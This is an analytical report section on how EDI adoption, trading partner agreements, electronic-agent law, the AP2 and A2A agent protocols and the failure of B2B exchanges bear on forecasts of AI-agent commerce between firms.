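A hypothetical supplier sells $400,000 of goods a year, 20% of them to one hub. At a 10% profit margin, the hub's $80,000 of orders earn the supplier $8,000 a year. Installing EDI costs $10,000 and saves the supplier nothing. If the supplier would lose the hub's business by refusing, the profit it keeps by complying still covers the cost of EDI in 15 months.

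Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| None | 15 months |
| EDI also saves the supplier $2,000 a year | 12 months |
| The hub pays half the cost | 7½ months |
| The supplier sees only an even chance that the hub will carry out its threat | 30 months |
| The hub buys 8% of the supplier's output | 37½ months |
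| The supplier buys a basic system for $500 | About 3 weeks |

The costs are realistic for the period. Iacovou and colleagues estimated that EDI software on a separate personal computer cost a few hundred dollars, while a system connected to a firm's other software could cost more than $10,000.

The $500 system helps to explain why so many firms retyped their orders. A mandate requires a supplier to exchange messages with the hub, and a basic system does that. Since this is enough to keep the hub's business, the supplier would have to recover the other $9,500 through its own savings. At $2,000 a year, that would take almost five years, so a small firm could reasonably decide to buy only the basic system.

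The example leaves out running costs and assumes the supplier couldn't replace the lost orders. A supplier with other customers waiting would lose less than $8,000 by refusing, and a hub with few alternative suppliers might be unwilling to drop it.

### Evidence from suppliers

Iacovou and colleagues tested the role of dependence in the summer of 1993 by interviewing managers at seven small suppliers to the government of British Columbia. The province planned to move its purchasing to EDI by 1996. Five of the suppliers did not have EDI.

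| Supplier | Dependence on the government | Benefits it saw in EDI | Money and computer skills | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food wholesaler | High | Low | Low | High |
| Waste recycler | High | Low | Low | High |
| Engineering firm | High | High | Low | High |
| Video and print producer | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Commercial printer | Low | Low | High | Low |

All five firms' willingness to adopt EDI matched how much they depended on sales to the government. The food wholesaler's manager saw little use in EDI but would adopt it to keep the government's business, which took 20% of the firm's output. The two reluctant firms had the computers and skills to adopt EDI easily, but each sold less than 8% of its output to the government. The video producer's manager expected EDI to be "a pain in the neck to implement".

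If dependence had no effect, the three dependent firms out of five would still be exactly the three willing ones one time in ten, so the study is suggestive at best. It also recorded what managers said they would do about a system that didn't yet exist, and agreeing to adopt a system is easier than paying for it. The recycler, for example, had working capital of only about $40,000, and a fully connected system would have taken a quarter of it.

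The other two suppliers, which already had EDI, illustrate the remaining terms of the condition. One, an office-furniture retailer, bought 60% of its goods from a single company, which pressed it to adopt EDI and paid for the installation, maintenance and training. The other, a maker of cleaning chemicals, started its own EDI project because its managers expected to save money and win new customers. Both were willing to join the government's system although neither depended on the government as a customer, and it accounted for less than 3% of the retailer's sales. A firm that has already paid for EDI can add another partner at little extra cost.

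Hart and Saunders (1993) surveyed suppliers of a large chemical company and a large office-supply firm. Among suppliers that had adopted EDI, the correlation between their dependence on the customer and the power the customer had exercised was 0.60. Customers evidently put more pressure on suppliers that depended on them more. But this correlation can't show whether the pressure made suppliers adopt EDI, because it leaves out the firms that resisted.

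In a larger study, *Empirical Test of an EDI Adoption Model*, Chwelos and colleagues (2001) asked senior purchasing managers about their firms' intentions to adopt EDI. External pressure and readiness (having the money and skills) were both considerably more important than the benefits the managers expected. The result for pressure agrees with the Canadian interviews, but the result for readiness does not, because among the British Columbia firms without EDI, the readiest were the reluctant ones. One reason for the difference may be that purchasing managers handle what a firm buys, so their firms may have had more choice about adopting EDI than a small supplier facing its main customer.

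In the Dutch study, van Heck and Ribbers surveyed 137 firms with fewer than 100 employees between November 1997 and February 1998. For the 54 firms that used EDI, they measured how far each had adopted it and connected it to other systems and partners. For the rest, they measured the intention to do so. They then calculated how much of the variation between firms on these measures each factor could explain by itself.

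| Factor | Variation explained among 54 users | Variation explained among 83 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| External pressure | 41.2% | 8.5% |
| Expected benefits | 7.6% | 50.0% |
| Readiness | 0.0% | 16.9% |

Pressure mattered most among firms that had adopted EDI and least among those that had not, possibly because the firms under heavy pressure had already adopted it. The remaining firms would then have faced little pressure and differed mainly in the benefits they expected. People may also describe a future decision in terms of costs and benefits, and only later admit that a customer left them no choice.

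The 41% describes differences between Dutch firms, not the share of adoptions that pressure caused. A factor can explain large differences between firms even if it affects only a few of them. When van Heck and Ribbers sorted the 54 users into types, only 8 fell into high-pressure types and 46 into low-pressure ones. Of those 46, 22 had both the resources and the motive to adopt EDI unprompted. The other 24 lacked one or both, and the model predicted that they would not adopt.

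The count of Dutch firms that felt pushed may be too low. Financial firms made up a fifth of the sample but less than 2% of small Dutch businesses, and they may not face the same kind of dominant buyer as a maker of car parts. The researchers also combined demands from trading partners and competition from rivals into one measure of pressure, so a firm with one insistent customer and few rivals using EDI could have received a modest score. Even so, the count is a reason not to assume that every small EDI user was forced to adopt it.

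### What pressure failed to win

Hubs wanted suppliers to sign up for EDI and then send many messages of many kinds, including orders, invoices and shipping notices. Pressure seems to have been much less effective at getting suppliers to send those messages than at getting them to sign up.

In *Power and Trust* (1997), Hart and Saunders argue that EDI gives outsiders easier access to some of a firm's information, so a supplier that a customer has forced into EDI may feel exposed and resist further links. A supplier that trusts the customer has less reason to hold back. The argument is theoretical, but their later survey of suppliers, *Emerging Electronic Partnerships* (1998), supports much of it. The more power a customer had, the fewer messages and types of message its suppliers exchanged. Suppliers that trusted the customer used more types of message, but trust had no clear connection with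 the number they sent.

*Effects of Relational Factors and Channel Climate on EDI Usage* (Son, Narasimhan and Riggins, 2005) studied 233 suppliers already linked by EDI to a large American home-improvement retailer. It similarly found that suppliers used EDI more, in both volume and variety, when the retailer had invested in supporting them, but that the retailer's use of power had no such effect. The support worked best with suppliers that wanted a more cooperative relationship, and suppliers' cooperation depended partly on trust.

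Neither survey proves that pressure reduces use, because customers might apply more pressure to suppliers that use EDI too little, which would produce the same negative relationship. The Dutch results also suggest the opposite, since users under more pressure had adopted and connected EDI more fully. But the supplier's condition gives good reason to expect hubs to get shallow compliance. A threat to withdraw business gives a supplier a reason to set up the first link but no further reason to improve it, while a hub that pays for training or software lowers the cost of improvements.

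INPUT's interviews from 1992 fit this account. Only 10% of users were dissatisfied with EDI, and they were usually suppliers that had adopted it because a customer asked. Dissatisfied firms had an average of two people working on EDI, half as many as satisfied firms. One called it a "total waste of time; fax works better". In British Columbia, all five suppliers without EDI, including the three that were eager to please the government, planned to run it on a separate computer and process the printed messages by hand.

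Shallow compliance may be less of an obstacle to agent commerce. If a retailer's agent places an order and a clerk at the supplier retypes it, the agent has still made the purchase, which is all the forecast question requires. Low order volume matters more, because the threshold depends on value. When a large buyer announces that all its suppliers must accept orders from agents, forecasters should therefore expect the number of connected suppliers to rise well before the value of trade does.

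### Base rates for speed and mandates

Comparing EDI's speed with the forecast event requires a common threshold. In 2019, 1% of US B2B e-commerce equaled about 0.5% of manufacturers' and wholesalers' total sales. EDI carried nearly 7% of wholesalers' sales in 2000, about 14 times that level, so it must have passed the threshold well before then.

We can estimate the date by working backwards. If EDI's share of sales had been growing at 32% a year, like the number of American users in the 1990s, it would have reached half of 1% around 1990. At the Dutch rate of 19%, it would have done so around 1985. EDI therefore took roughly 10 to 15 years from its first standards to reach that share. The estimate is uncertain because the value of trade may not have grown as fast as the number of users. Growth was slower later, with EDI's share of wholesalers' sales rising by only about 8% a year between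 2000 and 2010.

INPUT's 1991 survey is the most direct source on mandates. It found that 40% of users had adopted EDI because customers required or requested it, while 43% had started it themselves by approaching suppliers or customers. Excluding those who started it themselves, customer requirements and requests account for 70% of adoptions (40 of the remaining 57). INPUT did not separate requirements from requests, so some of the 40% may have been free to refuse. But each hub brings in many suppliers, so a survey with a large proportion of hubs would understate how many users adopted EDI under pressure. INPUT believed that most users were suppliers responding to an important customer.

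| Base rate | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first standards to half of 1% of sales | 10–15 years, in 1 case | Worked backwards from later growth |
| Time from first standards to 7% of wholesalers' sales | 25 years, in 1 case | Covers one sector |
| Users that adopted because customers required or requested it | 40 of every 100 (US, 1991) | Combines orders with requests |
| Users of types facing high pressure | 8 of 54 (Netherlands, 1997–98) | Many financial firms; includes pressure from rivals |
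| Dependent suppliers willing to adopt for a large customer | 3 of 3, against 0 of 2 others (Canada, 1993) | Very few firms; intentions only |

Mandates and strong requests account for an estimated 40% of EDI adoption, with a range from 15% to 70%. The range is wide because the studies sampled different kinds of firms and defined pressure differently.

The estimate applies most directly to hubs and their existing suppliers, which aren't strangers. A large platform can still attract an unknown firm with the prospect of new orders, so some of the hub's influence should carry over to hub-led trade between strangers. In trade without a scheme, a single unknown buyer has no existing business to withdraw, so the supplier's decision depends on what it expects to gain from dealing with strangers' agents and how much that costs.

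## What trading partner agreements settle, and what agent protocols settle instead

When an unknown buyer's agent places an order, the supplier needs to know whether the order binds the buyer and who pays if something goes wrong. EDI users settled these matters in advance by signing trading partner agreements. The American Bar Association's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement* (1990) covers sales of goods within the United States, and the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 19 October 1994* contains a model agreement for use across Europe. The report accompanying the American model, *The Commercial Use of Electronic Data Interchange* (1990), found existing commercial law inadequate for contracts made by EDI and advised partners to sign an agreement.

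Both models deal mainly with messages. Unless the partners decide otherwise, the European model leaves the terms of each sale, such as quality and delivery, to a separate contract.

### Receipt and acceptance

In both models a message takes effect when it reaches the receiver's computer. In an example from the American Bar Association, ABC sends XYZ an order and XYZ sends back an acceptance. While the acceptance waits in the mailbox of XYZ's value-added network (VAN), ABC sends a cancellation, which reaches XYZ before the acceptance reaches ABC. The association concludes that there is no contract. Under the traditional "mailbox rule" for letters, an acceptance generally takes effect when the supplier posts it, so ABC would have been bound. If the partners had no clause on receipt, XYZ might start making parts for an order that ABC believed it had cancelled.

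The American model also requires the receiver to return a functional acknowledgment (the 997 message) promptly, unless the partners agree otherwise, and treats it as conclusive proof of receipt. In the European Commission's model, the receiver must send an acknowledgment only if the sender asks for one. The receiver then has one business day to send it and may not act on the order before doing so. If nothing arrives in time, the sender can cancel the order by notifying the receiver. Without such a clause, a buyer who hears nothing doesn't know whether to order again and risk two deliveries or wait and risk getting none.

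A 997 confirms only receipt and format, so the American model lets partners name the message that counts as acceptance, such as a purchase order acknowledgment or a ship notice. Neither side then owes anything under the order until that message arrives. Without that choice, they could disagree about whether an automatic reply had committed the supplier to sell.

### Signatures and forged orders

American law required signed, written evidence of most sales of goods for $500 or more. If prices fell after ABC placed a $50,000 order, ABC could have tried to get out of the contract by arguing that an electronic message was neither written nor signed. Under the American Bar Association's model agreement, both firms agree that a properly sent message counts as writing and that a code inside it counts as a signature. The code can be as simple as the firm's name, as on a printed order form. Under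 the European model agreement, the partners give up any right to contest a contract solely because they made it by EDI.

A forger could easily copy a company name, so the American model requires each firm to take reasonable precautions against unauthorized messages. A firm that fails to do so may have to pay for the consequences, and the model's general limit on damages doesn't apply. Without this clause, ABC and XYZ could each blame the other for goods shipped to a thief.

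NAESB's *Trading Partner Agreement*, a 1998 text from the American gas industry, shows how partners checked each other's identity. Each firm had a private key, a secret code for signing or decrypting messages, and a matching public key, which it sent to its partner by email or on a diskette in the post. The partner then confirmed the key's "fingerprint", a short number calculated from it, by telephone or a similar method. The call was useful because each firm already knew whom to call.

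### Garbled messages and mistaken orders

The American model requires the receiver to tell the sender promptly if a message arrives unreadable or with important data missing. If the receiver stays silent, the sender's records determine what the message contained. A supplier that doesn't report a garbled order therefore can't later dispute the quantity in the buyer's records.

An optional clause makes each firm responsible for its own VAN's mistakes, or makes the sender responsible if both firms use the same VAN. The European Commission added that a firm is responsible for a VAN's failures if it requires its partner to use that VAN. This protects suppliers whose largest customer dictates which VAN they use.

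A mistaken order is harder to deal with when it is transmitted correctly. The American Bar Association gives the example of a firm that has never ordered more than 200 pencils and now orders 200,000. Because the message isn't garbled, neither party's records override the other's. The supplier can question or refuse the order before accepting it. After acceptance, the general law of mistake applies.

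UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law, compared twelve model agreements and sets of guidelines in *Electronic data interchange* (1991). One of them, a South African draft, protected the sender if the receiver should have noticed an obvious error. UNCITRAL warned that automation makes such errors more dangerous, because both firms may miss them until someone has acted on the contract.

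### Terms, records, confidentiality and disputes

EDI messages have no room for the small print on the back of a paper order. The American model agreement lets partners negotiate terms and attach them, attach each firm's standard form, or let the general law fill the gaps. Negotiated terms give the most certainty. If the partners attach both standard forms, and one promises a year's warranty while the other excludes warranties, they may find out which applies only after a part fails.

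The European Commission's model agreement requires each firm to keep every message, unaltered and in chronological order, for at least three years. Most member states required longer, often seven or ten years. The partners also agree to accept these records as evidence. Without such a clause, each firm could produce its own version of an order and challenge the other's in court.

Under the American model, nothing is confidential except the signature codes, unless the partners agree otherwise or the law protects it. If a supplier overlooks this default, a customer might show the supplier's prices to a rival. The European model instead lets the sender mark a message as confidential, and the receiver has to respect that.

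The European model also asks the partners to choose an arbitrator or a court and to name the law that governs their agreement. Otherwise a Spanish buyer and a German supplier in a dispute over goods might first have to argue about where to sue. NAESB's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement*, which follows much of the American Bar Association's wording, has a similar choice-of-law clause and excludes damages for indirect losses from messaging errors. If a lost $500 order stops a production line for a day, the firm responsible for the error doesn't have to pay for the lost production.

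Few EDI disputes reached court. UNCITRAL thought one reason might be that most EDI users had long-term relationships and considered lawsuits a wasteful way to settle their differences. The agreements may therefore have worked partly because both firms wanted to keep trading, which gave them more reason to compromise than strangers have.

### One agreement for every pair

If 100 buyers each trade with all of the same 1,000 suppliers, they need 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 agreements. If all the firms join a network with common rules, they need 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 connections, one for each firm. Firms don't trade with everyone, so 100,000 is a maximum. But if each buyer had 168 electronic partners, like the established users in INPUT's survey, the buyers would need 16,800 agreements, about 15 times the number of connections.

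Suppose an agreement costs the two firms $300 in staff and legal time. That is 0.3% of the value of a $100,000 relationship but 60% of the value of a single $500 order. Model agreements reduce this cost by sparing firms the drafting, which was one of the European Commission's aims. Partners still have to complete a technical annex covering matters such as message types, time limits and security checks.

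A group of firms can also adopt the European model together, so one text covers all of them. This comes close to scheme-based trade, but it doesn't cover firms outside the group. UNCITRAL identified this as the main weakness of all the agreements it studied, because a contract can't regulate the rights of anyone who hasn't joined it. It expected contracts to work within closed networks but thought an open environment would need new law.

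### What the law now supplies

UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce is a template that legislatures can enact with or without changes. It allows an electronic message to serve as writing, a signature or evidence if it does the same job as paper, and it provides default rules on when a message counts as received and who counts as its sender. According to UNCITRAL, 88 states and 171 jurisdictions have adopted laws based on or influenced by the model. Some of these laws differ considerably from it, so the count overstates how uniform the law is.

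The American version is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which a national commission drafted in 1999 for the states to enact. According to UNCITRAL's list, 38 states had enacted it by the end of 2001, and every state except New York had by 2021. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies nationwide, though it largely gives way to state law where a state has enacted UETA in its official form.

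Both statutes cover "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each action. Under UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. Under E-SIGN, a court can't reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. These definitions are broad enough to include today's AI agents. American law has recognised contracts between programs for about 25 years, so a forecaster shouldn't expect rapid growth in agent commerce merely because another country passes a similar law.

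UETA does less about mistakes. A person dealing with a program can sometimes undo their own error. If two programs make the contract, the general law of mistake usually applies, unless the firms agreed on a procedure for catching errors and one of them did not use it.

UNCITRAL returned to the subject in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, which covers systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable (UNCITRAL, 2025). If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system to carry it out. That person can't avoid responsibility solely because the result was unexpected.

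A further article, for states that want a rule on unexpected actions, limits what the other side can gain from them. The other party can't rely on the action if two conditions hold:

- the firm using the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it.

Suppose ABC's agent orders 200,000 pencils instead of 200. If XYZ has filled orders for 200 every month for years, it should suspect a mistake and probably can't hold ABC to the order. A supplier that has never heard of ABC could plausibly take it for a wholesaler, so ABC would probably be bound. The same rule therefore gives buyers less protection when they deal with strangers.

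The 2024 model has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. Commonwealth countries may adopt similar rules through the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade, which covers automated contracting, according to the law journal CILJ. That law is partly meant to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer models, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. UNCITRAL also decided on future work on automated contracting in July 2026. But the forecast question is about sales by US firms, and UETA and E-SIGN matter much more to those sales than foreign enactments do.

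### How AP2 records permission to buy

An agent protocol is a set of technical rules for how agents exchange messages. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, records what a user has allowed an agent to buy in signed documents called mandates. For example, a workshop manager could sign a mandate that allows an agent to buy 50 drill bits for at most $400 while the manager is away.

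1. The agent repeats its understanding of the task. The manager confirms it on a "trusted surface", a screen designed to obtain informed consent, and proves their identity with a fingerprint or similar check.
2. The manager signs the conditions digitally. This creates an "open" Checkout Mandate, which permits a purchase but doesn't yet specify a final order.
3. The agent looks for a seller. The seller draws up an exact order and signs it to show that it will supply the goods.
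4. Once the agent determines that the order meets the conditions, the mandate is "closed". A seller that isn't sure it can meet the manager's needs can ask the manager to return and confirm.
5. A separate Payment Mandate goes to the seller and to the company that holds the manager's payment details. The card network and the manager's bank may receive it too, along with a signal that an agent was involved.

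A digital signature is calculated from the text and the signer's private key. If someone changed $400 to $4,000 after the manager signed, the signature would no longer match the text. The seller can keep the mandate as evidence in case the manager later denies approving the purchase.

In an earlier version of AP2, the conditions for purchases made while the user was absent were called an Intent Mandate. It could include an expiry time and the agent's plain-language account of what the user had asked for. A Cart Mandate recorded purchases that the user approved on the spot.

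Mandates improve on EDI signatures by showing what a person authorized as well as which firm sent an order. They are less helpful when the instructions are vague. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but the user and the agent could disagree about what counts as close.

When the buyer is a firm rather than a private shopper, a seller can verify that the manager signed without knowing whether the firm lets the manager spend $400, because the earlier version of AP2 defines the user as an individual human. The firm may still be bound if it gave the seller good reason to believe that the manager had authority, but a seller that hasn't dealt with the firm before has little past conduct to rely on.

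AP2 provides evidence that payment networks can use when they set their own rules for who bears the loss from an erroneous purchase, but it does not set those rules.

### How an agent shows who it works for

Agent2Agent (A2A), another protocol, helps agents find out what other agents do. Google launched it in 2025, and the Linux Foundation now manages it. Each agent has an "agent card", a short file that its operator usually publishes at a standard place on its website. XYZ's card might include its sales agent's name, the services it offers, such as quoting prices and checking stock, the address for messages and the way callers must prove their identity. ABC's agent reads the card and sends a request. XYZ's agent can then report that it is working on the task, needs more information, has finished or refuses.

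These status reports partly serve the purpose of a 997. But "completed" means only that the agent has finished its task, and A2A doesn't define it as legal acceptance of an order. Two firms could agree to treat it that way, just as EDI partners chose which message would count as acceptance.

XYZ writes its own card, so an impostor could publish one in XYZ's name. The web's security certificates can show that a card came from a particular website, and an optional digital signature can show that nobody has altered it. Neither shows that the website belongs to a genuine parts supplier. The appendix to NAESB's model agreement called for more information, including each company's address, contact person and number in Dun & Bradstreet's business directory.

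Agent registries try to connect an agent to the organisation behind it. In a typical design, the organisation proves that it controls a website or submits company documents, and the registry stores the agent's identifier and public key. When the agent contacts a seller, it signs the request, and the seller checks the signature against the stored key. The registry can remove an agent that misbehaves. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses this approach to let sellers recognise shopping agents that Visa has approved.

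How much a registry entry proves depends on what the registry's operator checked. Control of a website is easy to verify, but it is weak evidence that a firm exists because a website costs little to obtain. Company documents are better evidence, although they don't show that the firm can pay.

Under the earlier version of AP2, participants were expected to begin with lists of approved agents that each compiled by hand. If 100 buyers used agents from five developers, 1,000 sellers would have to make at most 5,000 decisions to admit an agent, rather than 100,000 agreements with individual buyers. There are fewer decisions because sellers approve developers, not buyers. XYZ might know that a reputable company built ABC's agent and still know nothing about ABC. But under UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, ABC is normally the party bound by the agent's actions, so a registry that identifies only the developer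 omits the firm XYZ would have to sue.

### The clauses that remain

The table compares what an American firm gets from the law with what AP2, A2A and registries provide together. The ratings assume that both firms use all three, though many firms won't.

| Clause | General law | Agent protocols | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the parties | Missing | Partly supplied | Which firm stands behind the agent |
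| Receipt | Supplied | Partly supplied | How quickly the other side must reply |
| Acceptance | Partly supplied | Supplied | Little, if the seller signs the order |
| Signature | Supplied | Supplied | Whether the signer may commit the firm |
| Forged orders | Partly supplied | Partly supplied | Who pays if someone steals a key |
| Garbled messages | Partly supplied | Supplied | Little, since software detects altered data |
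| Mistaken orders | Partly supplied | Partly supplied | Who pays for a mistake within the agent's limits |
| Terms of sale | Partly supplied | Partly supplied | Warranties and indirect losses |
| Records | Supplied | Partly supplied | How long each side keeps the mandates |
| Confidentiality | Partly supplied | Partly supplied | What the seller does with the buyer's data |
| Disputes | Partly supplied | Missing | A forum cheap enough for small orders |

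Several ratings are "partly supplied" because a default rule exists but may not suit the firms. If the parties set no price or place of delivery, for instance, American sales law can fill in both. It can also make a seller liable for a stopped production line if the seller had reason to know of the risk, and a seller of $500 parts would probably want to exclude that liability. AP2 protects card details by keeping them from the shopping agent, but it doesn't stop a seller from telling a rival how much ABC buys.

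Identity gaps are the easiest to close with technology. A stricter registry could name the buying firm as well as the developer, and a firm could publish a signed statement of who may spend how much. Technology can't settle who should bear the loss from a stolen key or a foolish purchase, because that is a choice about money. Either the two firms agree on it, a network sets a rule for all its members, or a court applies the general law afterwards.

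AI agents might make the agreement itself much cheaper, since two agents could in principle negotiate warranties, confidentiality and a choice of court as part of their first order. If each agreement cost cents instead of $300, needing 100,000 of them would no longer be much of an obstacle.

Such an agreement would still depend on the firms being able and willing to honour it. A buyer can obtain a stranger's promise of a refund in seconds and then spend more than the order was worth trying to enforce it. Arbitration helps with larger sums. Most of the states in UNCITRAL's (2026) status table have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. But the firms must first have agreed to arbitrate, and arbitrators charge fees.

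For a $500 order, a network's rules can be more useful than a better contract. A network can settle disputes by a standard procedure, expel a firm that ignores the result and, if its rules provide for it, compensate the other side. ABC and XYZ can write the same procedure into their agreement, but neither can stop the other from trading with anyone else.

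## Counting the B2B exchanges that failed and finding out why

B2B exchanges were an early attempt to replace thousands of separate agreements with one set of rules. A firm that registered with an exchange could deal with any other member. This came close to scheme-based trade when neither buyers nor sellers owned the exchange, but when large buyers owned it, they set the terms, as in hub-led trade. The broadest count puts failures nearer to half of the exchanges, although many people remember almost all of them failing.

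### Announced, launched or trading

In 2001, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton looked for exchanges in four regions of the world. According to strategy+business' *B2B Benchmark*, it found 2,233 that had been announced, but only 1,802 had information at their web addresses. The other 431 had either never opened or already failed. Of the 1,802, 92% were independents. The rest were 92 consortia and 57 private networks, which single companies such as Dell ran for their own customers and suppliers.

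This definition was broad, since some of the 1,802 offered only information or help with transport. George Day, a marketing professor, and Adam Fein, a consultant, counted only sites where firms could find trading partners and arrange deals. In a 2001 draft of their study, they put the number at 280 at the end of 1999 and 1,500 a year later.

The final version, by Day, Fein and Ruppersberger (2003), in *Shakeouts in Digital Markets*, followed independent exchanges in eight industries. The trade magazine Supply House Times lists the industries, which ranged from groceries to electronic components. Fein gave the main result in InternetNews' *B2B or Boom 2 Bust?*: 43% of the exchanges survived from April 2000 to July 2002. That is 27 months, or 2.25 years. If the same proportion failed each year, then:

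> yearly survival rate = 0.43^(1/2.25) = 0.69

About 31% of the exchanges still open therefore failed each year. At that rate, out of 100 exchanges, 69 would be left after one year, 47 after two years and 43 after 27 months.

Three other counts give different rates. Supply House Times reported that 700 exchanges of all kinds remained in July 2002. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, describes a follow-up of nearly 2,000 B2B marketplaces, 55% of which were still active in September 2004. Matook and Vessey, in *Types of Business-to-Business E-Marketplaces* (2008), revisited a group of German marketplaces four years after first studying them.

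| Exchanges counted | Period | Still operating | Failure rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independents in eight industries | April 2000 to July 2002 | 43% | 31% |
| All exchanges | End of 2000 to July 2002 | 700 of 1,500 | 38% |
| B2B marketplaces of all types | To September 2004 | 55% of nearly 2,000 | 12–17% |
| German independents | Four years, ending by 2008 | 7 of 14 | 16% |

The third rate is 12% counting from March 2000 and 17% counting from mid-2001. The later start date is probably closer to correct, because Tim Laseter co-wrote both the Booz Allen survey and the follow-up, and the two may cover largely the same marketplaces. A list from 2001 leaves out exchanges that had already closed, which makes survival look better than it was. The two lower rates also cover calmer years after 2002.

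The survival rate also depends on which exchanges are counted. If 55% of Booz Allen's 1,802 exchanges survived, that is 991 exchanges, or 44% of the 2,233 announced. One could also leave out exchanges that never did much business. Nobody recorded how many of the 1,802 traded regularly, but eWeek's *Dodging Icebergs* (2001) reported that nearly all marketplaces handled an insignificant number of trades. If, for example, 200 traded regularly and 140 of those survived, the survival rate would be 70%.

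The survival rate also depends on what counts as a survivor. Of the 14 German independents, seven still ran a marketplace after four years. Two more had become consulting firms, one an auction platform and one an information portal. If these four count, 11 of the 14 survived. The figure of seven is more relevant to a forecast of trade between strangers, because a consulting firm doesn't bring buyers and sellers together.

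When Laseter and colleagues asked people how many internet companies had failed, most guessed a much higher figure, around 90%. Forecasts may have contributed to that impression. In 2000 Forrester predicted that only 180 exchanges would remain by 2003, assuming each market had room for two or three. InternetNews later reported that about 200 would survive through 2003 "if the current shakeout trend continues". But if 31% failed each year, the 700 exchanges of July 2002 would have shrunk to about 400 by the end of 2003. A drop to 200 would have required a failure rate of 57% a year.

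Most independent exchanges in the eight industries did close. The evidence doesn't support saying the same of all B2B marketplaces.

### Why buyers and sellers stayed away

A buyer on an exchange needs a seller who has the right goods on the right day. Suppose each seller has a 2% chance of having them. The buyer's chance of finding at least one such seller is 18% with 10 sellers and 87% with 100. A buyer who fails four times out of five soon stops looking, which gives sellers less reason to list their goods. An exchange that doesn't attract many traders quickly will therefore lose the ones it has.

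Competition between exchanges made this harder. If ten exchanges divide 100 sellers equally, a buyer on any of them has only the 18% chance, even though the industry has enough sellers for a good market. Booz Allen found 106 exchanges in transport and logistics alone. *An Empirical Analysis of the Determinants of Success of Food and Agribusiness* (Montealegre, Thompson and Eales, 2007) studied 128 food and farm sites, of which 71 were still operating. It estimated that each extra competitor cut a site's odds of survival by 5%, but this result was not statistically significant. Among farm sites, the estimated cut was 15% and statistically significant.

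Chemdex, an early independent exchange for laboratory supplies, couldn't attract enough customers. Its owner, Ventro, decided to close it and a sister exchange, Promedix, in early 2001, laying off 235 people and writing off about $400 million. Ventro's chief executive, Dave Perry, had believed that an exchange must stay independent of the industry it served. "It was just wrong," he told eWeek. Ventro had no industry partner to connect it with the buyers it wanted, and Chemdex's alliance with the distributor VWR Scientific came too late. All four of Ventro's newer exchanges had part-owners from their industries.

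Reverse auctions gave many suppliers a different reason to stay away. Suppliers bid against each other to fill a buyer's order, and the price falls. A supplier with costs of $92 earns $8 on a part that sells for $100. If bidding lowers the price by 10%, the supplier loses $2 on every part. Booz Allen found consistent reports of double-digit savings for buyers and a significant squeeze on most suppliers' margins. A supplier with loyal customers had little reason to join, so an exchange could end up without the suppliers that buyers most wanted. In Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Day added that auctions tend to undermine long-standing relationships with suppliers.

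Yet many sites that ran auctions survived. Among the food and farm sites, 14 of the 22 with auctions survived, compared with 29 of the 61 with an exchange, where many buyers and sellers post bids and offers. After allowing for other differences, Montealegre and colleagues estimated that auctions roughly tripled a site's odds of survival, while an exchange cut them by two-thirds. FreeMarkets, which ran auctions for industrial buyers, was still in business in late 2002, and its quarterly loss had narrowed to $3 million.

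A likely explanation is that suppliers will join an auction when an important customer asks them to, for the same reason they adopted EDI. An independent exchange with no customers of its own couldn't apply that pressure.

Buyers were often happy with their existing suppliers. Day and Fein describe building contractors who phone a local distributor and receive materials on site the same day or the next morning. If an exchange offers $1,000 of materials for 3% less but delivers a day later, the contractor saves $30 and may have to pay an idle crew several hundred dollars. Large industrial customers had been reducing their number of suppliers for a decade and cared more about the total cost of buying than about the price. One investor in a failed exchange for industrial supplies, which had used up more than $50 million, admitted having thought that buyers "would want to surf the Web".

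Neoforma stayed in business but changed whom it connected. It started as an open exchange for medical products, then used the money from its public share offering to become a software company, building marketplaces that helped firms manage relationships they already had. SciQuest made a similar move, from an open exchange for the life sciences to private markets for about twenty large drug companies. According to *Survival Course* (Hicks, 2001), the steel exchange e-Steel earned about 80% of its revenue from software licences by August 2001. These companies found customers for electronic trade mainly among firms that wanted to use it with partners they had chosen themselves.

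Some firms also feared that an exchange would reveal their orders to competitors. An order can show what a firm is about to make and how much it pays for parts. On a shared exchange, orders pass through a company that also serves the firm's competitors, and in a consortium the competitors may own that company. Knowledge at Wharton lists better protection against such leaks as one advantage of private networks.

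Altra, an energy exchange, and Arbinet, which traded telecommunications capacity, reduced the risk of leaks by hiding the names of buyers and sellers for much of a deal. Hicks judged both to be among the three strongest independents in 2001. But anonymity was already customary in their industries, so their success is weak evidence that secrecy would have saved other exchanges. None of these sources includes a count of the firms that stayed away for fear of leaks, and this explanation has the least support.

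### Fees and quarrelling owners

Exchanges tried to charge sellers between 2% and 5% of each sale. According to Day and Fein, that was more than half of a typical distributor's net margin. A distributor with a net margin of 3.5% keeps $350 from a $10,000 order. A 2% fee would take $200 of that, and a 5% fee would turn the profit into a loss of $150. A seller might accept such a fee for a customer it would not otherwise have found, but not for an existing customer who had moved an order online.

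Competition soon pushed some fees down to 0.25%, which didn't cover the exchanges' costs. An exchange that costs $20 million a year to run needs $1 billion of annual trade to break even at a 2% fee, and $8 billion at 0.25%. Fees were low from the start on exchanges for commodities and similar goods. *Why did electronic B2B marketplaces fail?* (Luomakoski, 2010) gives a typical rate of about 1%, falling to 0.25% for large volumes, and says traditional brokers charged substantially more.

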